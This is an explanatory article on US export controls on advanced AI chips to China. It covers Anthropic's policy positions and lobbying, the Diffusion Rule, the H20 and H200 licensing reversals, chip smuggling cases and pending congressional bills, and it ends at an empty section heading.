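# Neerav Kingsland, Anthropic and US export controls on AI chips to China

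## Neerav Kingsland's public record and how the chip controls developed

Neerav Kingsland is a business executive at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic has pressed the US government for tighter export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China. Export controls are government rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of certain goods or technology abroad. Kingsland has made no known public statement about those controls, China, or DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose models prompted much of the debate about whether the controls work. The policy statements come from the company or from three others at Anthropic: Dario Amodei, its chief executive; Jack Clark, a co-founder; and Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy.

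### Kingsland's role

The public record on Kingsland is short. MWC Barcelona's *Neerav Kingsland*, an undated speaker biography from the Mobile World Congress trade fair that was online by October 2024, lists him as Anthropic's Chief Business Officer and credits him with leading work on fundraising, sales and partnerships. Searches found no later title, but his may have changed since. Before joining Anthropic, he coached founders of AI safety start-ups. Before that, he led philanthropic giving for Reed Hastings of Netflix and helped rebuild the New Orleans public school system after Hurricane Katrina. He has degrees from Tulane University and Yale Law School. The biography does not mention chips or China, and searches found no statement by him on either subject elsewhere.

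Kingsland's view of the controls can't be inferred from Anthropic's position, because a handful of people decide what a company tells the government and their colleagues may disagree. An executive who disagrees with his employer on a matter outside his own job will usually keep quiet, so his silence is about equally consistent with agreement, disagreement and lack of interest. His job doesn't indicate his view either, since someone who sells Claude could plausibly like the controls because they hamper Chinese competitors or dislike them because they irritate foreign customers.

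### Why the controls target chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training builds the model by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until it predicts its data well. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Both consist mostly of multiplying big grids of numbers. Specialised chips, most of them designed by the US firm Nvidia, do this faster than ordinary processors because they do many calculations in parallel. People in the field call computing capacity "compute".

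Training an AI model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice sustains perhaps 40% of that. Five thousand H100s would train this model in about five weeks. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has about 15% of the H100's processing speed, so five thousand H20s would need nearly eight months. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes far more computation than this one.

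During inference, a chip has to read the model's parameters out of memory to produce each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory is a little faster than the H100's, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. Much of the later dispute over the H20 arose because it is a poor chip for training but a good one for inference. Training also depends on the speed of the links between chips, because it splits one model across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results.

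McGuire (2025) testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November that advanced chips are critical to both AI leadership and military modernisation. He called the machines that make them the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. Controls on chips and controls on these machines depend on each other, because limits on chip sales stop being effective once China can make equivalent chips.

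### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. An exporter first works out which entry on the bureau's control list covers its product. It then checks where the product is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is required, the exporter has to apply and wait while BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State.

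Whether an exporter gets a licence depends on the review policy, which BIS sets separately from the licence requirement. BIS rejects nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but may approve them with conditions under case-by-case review. The US government can therefore move from a near-ban to conditional sales without removing any chips from the control list, as it did in the H200 decision described below.

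US rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's products, but under the "foreign direct product rule", goods made abroad with US technology or equipment can still need a US licence.

### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The policy predates the current AI boom. Since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, the US government has sought stronger controls with the stated aim of restricting China's access to advanced chips, its ability to make them, and its access to related computing and AI applications. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went further and declared it a national security imperative to secure "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International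 Studies in Washington, begins its account of the controls with that line.

The first big rule came weeks later, on 7 October 2022, according to the legal note *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*. It added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 3B090 for chipmaking equipment to the control list, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* explains. Chinese companies could no longer buy either without a licence.

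The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it passed both a threshold for processing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's processing speed, cut the link speed from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, and sold the result in China as the H800. These sales were legal for about a year, and DeepSeek was among the buyers.

BIS closed the gap with a rule released on 17 October 2023. *U.S. Further Tightens Export Controls and Further Restricts China's Access* (Yang and Shah, 2023) explains that the new rule dropped "interconnect bandwidth", the link speed, as a test. The rule still tested processing power, which BIS measures as "total processing performance" (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The main threshold is 4,800, and the H800 scores about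 15,800, so its slower links no longer exempted it. A further test, of performance relative to chip area, made it harder to avoid the controls by using many small chips in place of one large one.

The same round of rules extended the controls beyond China to the countries in Country Group D, the part of the US export rules that lists destinations of concern, according to Berkeley Lab. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Expands Export Controls on Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* reports that BIS also added 13 more organisations to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply US goods to anyone on that list. Nvidia designed a chip to fit the new limit, as it had with the old one. This chip, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,400.

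By the end of 2024, much of the effort had shifted to chips and equipment that reached China through third countries. The December 2024 update added 140 organisations, including Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean ones, to the Entity List to address the risk of diversion. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the update as a continuation of the 2022 and 2023 strategy, whose first aim was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

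The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended that logic worldwide, sorting countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, kept nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo got practically none. The middle tier held everyone else, well over a hundred countries including India, Israel and Poland. Buyers there could import small quantities freely, but BIS capped larger purchases at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Only companies that qualified for a trusted status were exempt from the cap. The rule also covered model weights, a model's trained parameters, for the first time. It applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models, whose parameters are published for anyone to use.

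Exporters were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm briefing Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, as background, protests from industry and US allies and a promised replacement that was never fully defined. Draft rules circulated in March 2026, but the Diffusion Rule was not formally rescinded until November. For eighteen months it remained formally in effect but unenforced, and exporters had to guess which parts of it still counted as guidance.

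### Reversals on the H20 and the H200

While the worldwide rule was failing, policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government notified Nvidia, without issuing a new public rule, that the H20 chip now needed a licence. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it made them conditional on Nvidia handing over 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and sales stayed small.

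On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. This was a much bigger step than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing speed. It matches the H100's speed and has more and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the threshold that BIS had defended since 2023.

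BIS put the decision into regulation in January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of up to roughly the H200's class. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) lists conditions that exporters must meet. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the exporter's shipments of that chip to US customers, counted in units or in overall performance. This cap therefore rises with US sales. The exporter must also ensure that the chips do not go to military, intelligence or weapons-related uses.

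The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing. The chips then go on to China.

BIS may not have applied the case-by-case review strictly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressured staff to speed up approvals. If the sources are right, outsiders can learn more about the policy from the approvals than from the written conditions.

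### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Up to this point, the controls applied to the physical chip. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent time on one over the internet from a data centre in a third country. An interim final rule, which applies at once while the public can still comment, has restricted this since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies getting round existing restrictions through remote computing arrangements. In its press release, BIS also says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd because writing such rules is BIS's job. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

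The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one site or across several that operate as a unit. That is about 760 H200s, which would need seven or eight months for the modest training run sketched earlier. Chinese customers below the threshold can therefore do a good deal of inference and small training runs, but can't build a frontier model. An operator who bought chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

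BIS also required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States were excluded from this requirement. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

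Some of this may still change, as the comment period runs until 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable, so those may be disputed too.

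The firm's list of changes does not include the January 2026 policy on direct sales. So as of December 2026, an exporter can ask to ship a thousand H200s to a company in China and get case-by-case review, while a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence to rent that company the same chips.

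## What Anthropic has asked for and why

### The argument for controls

In April 2025, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and its case for export controls starts from this forecast. It defined powerful AI as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, operate a computer as a person does and work alone on a problem for days or weeks. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a response to the Diffusion Rule, warns that the first nation to build such systems will gain "a decisive strategic advantage".

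Compute matters because a model's performance improves predictably as its size, training data and training compute grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Better algorithms also help, but Anthropic argues that finding them takes compute too, since researchers have to run many experiments. By this argument, a country short of chips would fall behind in algorithms as well as hardware, and would do so faster once AI systems do much of the research.

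The United States and its allies lead in chips. According to Anthropic, Huawei's Ascend 910C does half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects. The low yield is the bigger problem for China, which has plenty of electricity to run inefficient chips but can't make enough of them.

Controls should widen this lead over time, because the best chips keep improving while the limit on what China may buy stays fixed. Anthropic expected that by 2027 countries confined to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model. It also estimated that chips improve twofold every two years. At that pace a tenfold gap takes nearly seven years to open, so the forecast fits a buyer limited to chips from about 2020, but no longer fits one who can get H200s.

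Anthropic argued that the controls were already working, citing a finding by the research group Epoch AI that American labs had been multiplying their training compute by five each year and Chinese labs by three. But Epoch dates the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, about a year before the first big chip rule came in October 2022. Something else, perhaps Beijing's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies, must explain that first year. The controls may have kept growth slow afterward, but these figures alone aren't enough to establish that.

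Anthropic's fullest account of why a lead matters is *2028*, published in May 2026. The need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian governments, and the paper warns that AI could remove that limit. Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance, partly by speeding up research in other technologies.

Its remaining argument is that companies in a close race have less time to test models for safety before release. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. A lead over China would relieve only some of the pressure on American labs, since they also race each other. The lead would give them time for testing, but they or their government would have to choose to use it that way.

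### The requests of 2025

In March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for a national AI plan, Anthropic asked it to put export controls on the H20 chip, which was still legal to sell in China, and to require formal agreements with governments that wanted to host large numbers of US chips. The government began requiring a licence for H20 exports the next month, though there is no evidence that Anthropic's request influenced the decision.

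In its April comments, Anthropic mainly asked the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule and bring it into force on schedule, even while revising it. Anthropic feared that any delay would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips. Those companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the licence requirement was introduced, on top of the about one million that Nvidia shipped in 2024.

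Anthropic also recommended three changes to the policy:

- **Agreements between governments.** Middle-tier countries with good data centre security could obtain more chips by signing an agreement with the United States. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. They would align their export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
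- **A lower threshold for small orders.** Middle-tier buyers could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards their country's cap. Anthropic wanted a lower limit but left the number to the End-User Review Committee, a panel of four government members.
- **More money for enforcement.** BIS needed more funding, analysts and monitoring. Anthropic did not name an amount.

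Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warns that smugglers could place several small orders, each just under the limit. Three such orders would have supplied the 5,000-chip training run described earlier. Two weeks after Anthropic filed its comments, the administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

By December the dispute had moved on to much stronger chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China and urged it to block anything close to them, including "H200-class chips". Six days later President Trump approved H200 sales to China.

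Chhabra put at least as much weight on chipmaking equipment. Smugglers can move finished chips and buyers can stockpile them, but a full set of machines lets a country keep making its own. He wanted allied governments to match US restrictions and Chinese factories to lose access to essential allied tools, parts and servicing. He criticised the Biden administration for moving too slowly on this, although he had worked on technology policy in its National Security Council.

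Chhabra also asked Congress to consider closing off remote access to rented chips and frontier models. Three months earlier, Anthropic had barred majority-Chinese-owned companies from using Claude anywhere in the world, and he wanted similar restrictions across the industry. Finally, he recommended voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, agreed with allies.

To show that the danger was real, Chhabra described an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The campaign supports limits on who can use American models, but it has little bearing on chip sales because the attackers didn't need chips of their own.

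### Amodei's attack on the H200 sales

Amodei used much stronger language in a Bloomberg interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, calling the sales "crazy" and comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The criticism was awkward because Nvidia had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

The comparison to nuclear weapons is overdrawn, because an H200 also has civilian uses, such as running a shopping site. Amodei's underlying argument was that the United States is years ahead in making chips, that Chinese AI executives say a chip shortage holds them back, and that selling them the chips gives up that advantage.

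### The two scenarios for 2028

In one of the two scenarios the May 2026 paper describes, Washington has tightened the controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. China doesn't get the equivalent of a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set rules for the technology.

In the other scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China's economy and armed forces adopt them faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres around the world that use older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, help meet its demand at home.

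The pairing leaves out the cases that would test the argument. China could catch up despite tighter controls, through better algorithms or its own chips, or American labs could stay well ahead despite looser ones because they have more money. The paper shows only scenarios where policy decides the outcome, so it assumes much of what it sets out to prove. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, is harsher and accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence" in its own assertions.

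Much of the paper's case rests on two numbers. One, which Anthropic attributes to "one study", is that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. This is a projection that holds only if the United States strengthens its restrictions, so it isn't evidence of how large the gap is now.

The company's other measures of the gap all show a large US lead, but they differ widely on its size. Chhabra testified that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that US production was larger by about two orders of magnitude. Together those imply a gap of around 400-fold in output. The May paper puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, a 25-fold gap, and 2% in 2027. Nvidia and Huawei aren't the only producers, but they are the largest on each side, so the difference between the estimates is hard to explain.

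The paper doesn't explain where the lead of 12 to 24 months comes from, but it can be roughly derived from Epoch's growth rate. If American labs multiply their training compute by five each year, they take about 18 months to multiply it by 11. A rival with one-eleventh of the compute would then be about 18 months behind, which is the middle of Anthropic's range. This assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training and that the rival can't copy what the leader has learned. Anthropic estimates the present lead at only "at least several months" and attributes part of the shortfall to copying.

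Anthropic asked the US government to close the loopholes involving smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and to spend more on enforcement. It asked for action to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models without permission, that is, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. It also asked the administration to keep promoting American AI abroad.

### How the requests changed

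Anthropic has consistently wanted to deny China the strongest chip in dispute, which was the H20 in early 2025 and the H200 by the end of that year. It has also kept asking for more enforcement and for limits on remote access. The April 2025 comments included those limits as a condition for host countries, and the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on remote access.

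Anthropic's position on exports to countries other than China has shifted. In April 2025 it defended national caps on chip purchases, partly because they would force companies to build data centres in the United States. A year later it was urging the administration to "champion the export of American AI". The two positions are compatible if the exported chips go to trusted buyers and run American models, as Chhabra recommended. But Anthropic shifted its emphasis from limiting exports to promoting them after the Trump administration had done the same.

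Anthropic made requests about chipmaking equipment and distillation only after the Diffusion Rule had failed. Another request may have lapsed. Anthropic's April 2025 comments supported export restrictions on certain model weights, and BIS removed those restrictions in November 2026. The May 2026 paper did not include cancelling the H200 licences in its requests, although it listed licensed sales among the things that could help China catch up.

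### The smuggling dispute

The most quoted lines in Anthropic's April 2025 comments described smugglers hiding processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packing graphics chips with live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy and sensitive electronics this way.

Nvidia's criticism of the examples had some merit. Anthropic's own footnote shows that the woman with the false baby bump was carrying more than 200 Intel desktop processors, which have nothing to do with AI training. In another case, 53,000 banned chips went to China through South Korea for $12 million. At about $226 each, they can't have been advanced AI chips, since an H100 costs about $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures. The comments' stronger evidence was a Singapore fraud case involving $390 million of servers and press reports of smuggling deals worth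 more than $100 million.

Later cases supported Anthropic's broader claim. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced US chips to China, as Anthropic noted in its May paper. The alleged sum is far larger than any in the 2025 comments.

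Nvidia's position changed on 3 December 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee with regret that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission of something he had long denied.

Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing and is under investigation by the Justice Department. But NPR reports that he had learned in 2024 that the government was looking into Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let inspectors see all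 its chips. So Nvidia already had reason to take diversion seriously when it accused Anthropic in May 2025 of telling tall tales.

Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been diverted to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, uses an estimate of 140,000 in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. That estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which gave a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The low end would support a few modest training runs, and the high end would be enough to train a frontier model if one company could gather the chips in one place.

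### Three bills and the break with ITI

Anthropic supports three bills that would write much of its programme into law.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the current version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Act also covers remote access through overseas data centres. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren lead the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that backs it.

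To combat smuggling, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a House version of the measure, starts with a government assessment of which methods are reliable. Nvidia has already taken a partial step, saying on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its chip-tracking software.

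The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, Chhabra's other main concern. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, which would mostly affect ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. An earlier draft banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to allow it with US permission.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills. Senators then added all three bills to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

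The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, sent Congress a letter asking it to take the bills back out, arguing that they would hurt American companies in world markets. Anthropic, also a member, quit over the letter. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reported the departure on 8 September. ITI responded that its members broadly agreed the bills should not advance.

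The administration's attitude is less clear. Semafor reported White House opposition in August, but Curi wrote that the bills entered the Senate package after the White House had given technical help. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

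On 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding the measures to the final defence bill. According to Faisal, Scott's was the last approval the bills needed to be included. Congress still has to release and pass the combined text before they can become law, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed. Even if the bills pass in their current form, the government could still license H200 sales to China case by case, unless Congress blocked them.

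## The case against tighter controls

Opponents of tighter controls include two groups that agree on little else. Chipmakers, their trade groups and much of the Trump administration want American companies to sell more abroad, including to China. Some writers on AI risk object to racing China at all and think that talk of winning makes AI more dangerous.

### The argument for selling more

Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars before the first sale, so a company that sells more chips can spend more on the next design. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, made this case to the Senate Banking Committee on 11 June on behalf of ITI, the trade group that Anthropic later quit. He cited an industry figure that about three-quarters of US semiconductor sales in 2023 were outside the United States. But that figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country,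 so it is weak evidence of how much US companies earn from selling AI chips to China.

Nvidia's main argument is that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on its products. According to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), the company says limits on sales push China to develop its own chips faster and create long-term competitors. Programmers write AI software for a particular family of chips, and most know Nvidia's tools. Few will rewrite and retest their code for Huawei's chips while they can still buy Nvidia's. If they can't, they have to find and fix the faults in Huawei's software, and their purchases fund Huawei's next chip.

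When he was White House AI czar, David Sacks made a similar argument, saying that America wins if the world runs on its technology "rather than China's". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects this view to a disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. Anthropic wants to withhold chips because it expects powerful AI soon. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks) "a distraction". If he was right, market share over decades matters more than a lead of a year or two.

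Officials have since come closer to Anthropic's premise. The administration now calls the technology "super intelligence", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He still defended licensing H200s, calling the policy a "very firm line" because it kept stronger chips out of China.

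ITI also objects to how Congress wants to tighten the controls. Flynn argued that lawmakers shouldn't lock in technical limits for years when nobody knows how chips will develop. Curi reports that ITI called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". ITI (2025) had similarly called the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill meant to keep American buyers from waiting behind Chinese ones, "overly broad" and a strain on BIS. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill would also have restricted older chips that posed no security threat.

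ITI does support some controls. Flynn backed a $215 million (about 90%) budget increase for BIS. He also asked for joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment, because foreign companies can sell China machines that their American competitors can't. ITI and Anthropic therefore want much the same result on equipment, but ITI opposes the MATCH Act, which would set allies a deadline.

### The reply, and the test of dependence

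Supporters of controls answer that the sales help a rival more than they help American research. A June coalition letter from FDD Action (2026) says existing controls have "limited the competitiveness of PRC AI labs". A letter from the Foundation for American Innovation and two other conservative groups calls it "dangerous and shortsighted" to sell adversaries chips that also matter for cyber-warfare and weapons. Neither letter discusses research budgets, but the argument that the sales support them is weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips China doesn't buy to other customers. The argument works better for chips with no other buyer, such as the H20 stock Nvidia was left with in April 2025.

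The dependence claim is easier to test, because the US government has acted on it. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded that H200 sales would ease China's compute shortage in the short term but did not appear to be changing its push for its own chips. They cited an estimate that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s to Chinese buyers, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A million H200s could handle about 200 of the 5,000-chip training runs described earlier at once.

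According to the memo, Beijing was limiting the effect. Officials reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of Chinese chips, and warned companies against buying foreign chips they didn't strictly need. Tang and Tran expected H200s to be a stopgap while domestic production grew.

They wrote a month after the rule came out, so this was largely a forecast, but it has held up. Lawfare describes China as having "simultaneously approved and throttled" the imports. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips still weren't moving. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chip industry, although he thought the industry was probably many years behind.

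So the policy has done little so far to keep China dependent. Nvidia's argument depends on Chinese developers being free to choose their chips. Many of them might well choose Nvidia, but Beijing can overrule them, and it has good reason to, because relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off gives Washington leverage. Nvidia could reply that Beijing learned this from the controls of 2022 to 2025 and that the H200 came too late. That may be true, but nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls.

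The lack of orders also weakens Anthropic's case. Amodei criticized the H200 decision as a grave security mistake, but sales this small can't have given China much compute. The danger he described depends on Beijing reversing its position, which it could do at any time while the licensing policy remains in place.

### When Washington controlled Anthropic's own models

In his June testimony, Flynn warned that mandatory chip tracking would add to foreign fears of American technology. He cited European worries about a US "kill switch", which he called unfounded. The next day, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

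The order cited national security and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

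Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that strict controls cut the revenue companies need for their next products and push customers towards foreign substitutes. He writes that he has seen this happen with night vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption.

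But Reinsch doesn't side with the sellers, because he thinks they ignore how much technology leaks to China and Russia once American companies export it widely. He thinks these leaks matter more now that the United States has a capable rival. He sees no good level of control and concludes that the better course is to "run faster".

The episode supports his warning about substitutes more strongly for models than for chips. A company that loses access to Claude can often switch to another model within days, but a country cut off from Nvidia's chips needs years to build factories that can make replacements. So Anthropic could object to controls on its models and still defend controls on chips. But foreign customers had now seen Washington cut off an American AI product without warning, which made the fears Flynn had dismissed look reasonable.

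### The objection to racing

The second group of critics worries less about lost sales than that a race will make AI less safe. When an American lab cuts its testing short to stay ahead, a Chinese rival sees it speed up and does the same, and each can then cite the other to justify hurrying. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes analysts who fear that the two countries could drive humanity "off a cliff".

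Transformer argues that American companies promoted the race with China partly because it helped them in Washington. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, using the rivalry to justify proposals ranging from new data centres to looser copyright rules.

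The article's other charge is that talk of a race makes agreement with Beijing harder. The administration's 2025 plan opened with a line about a race for global dominance. When it was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it undercut people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Chip controls can have the same effect, because Beijing may see any American offer of joint limits as another way to hold China back.

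Critics making this charge can point to a 2024 essay by Amodei, which described an "entente strategy". Under it, allied democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a superior military if they didn't. The Chinese Communist Party would have to give up power if China became a democracy, so it has a strong reason to try to catch up instead.

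Transformer is less convincing when it suggests that China isn't racing. It points out that China's main AI plan never mentions AGI and that the government hasn't pooled its compute for a big national project. Yet it also reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba want to build AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, tells the outlet that betting everything on scale makes little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. China's restraint may therefore be partly a result of the controls, in which case lifting them could start a race.

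The objection is also stronger against the slogans than against the controls. Someone who wants the whole world to build AI more slowly could support chip limits because those limits slow at least one competitor. If the US and Chinese governments ever agreed to cap the size of training runs, they would need to count and locate chips, and the tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act could help them do that.

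Anthropic answers that a lead gives American labs time for safety work. This became a more practical question in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs made commitments that Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses. A lab risks less by slowing down when its nearest Chinese rival is a year behind rather than a month. But the controls that preserve this lead could also prevent the United States and China from agreeing that both will slow down.

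### The talks with Beijing

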